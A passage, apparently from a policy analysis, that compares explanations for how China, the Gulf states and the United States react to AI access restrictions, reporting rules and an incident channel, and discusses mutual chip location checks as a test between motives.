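| Anthropic and the US government restrict access to AI systems | Counts against | Counts against | Commercial secrecy; fear of cyberattacks |
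| Gulf companies accept American reporting rules | Some support | Counts slightly against | Access to chips |
| China and the United States agree on an incident channel | Little evidence | Little evidence | Avoiding accidental conflict |

The weakness account explains the reactions of China and the Gulf states slightly better than the regime account does, and both explain the US reaction poorly. But resentment of one-sided controls explains the Chinese reactions almost as well as weakness does. These two motives would lead to different responses if the United States offered to put the same location checks on chips in both countries. A government that objected mainly to unequal treatment would have much less reason to refuse, while one that was hiding smuggled chips would still want to keep them unrecorded, even if it could see every chip in America.
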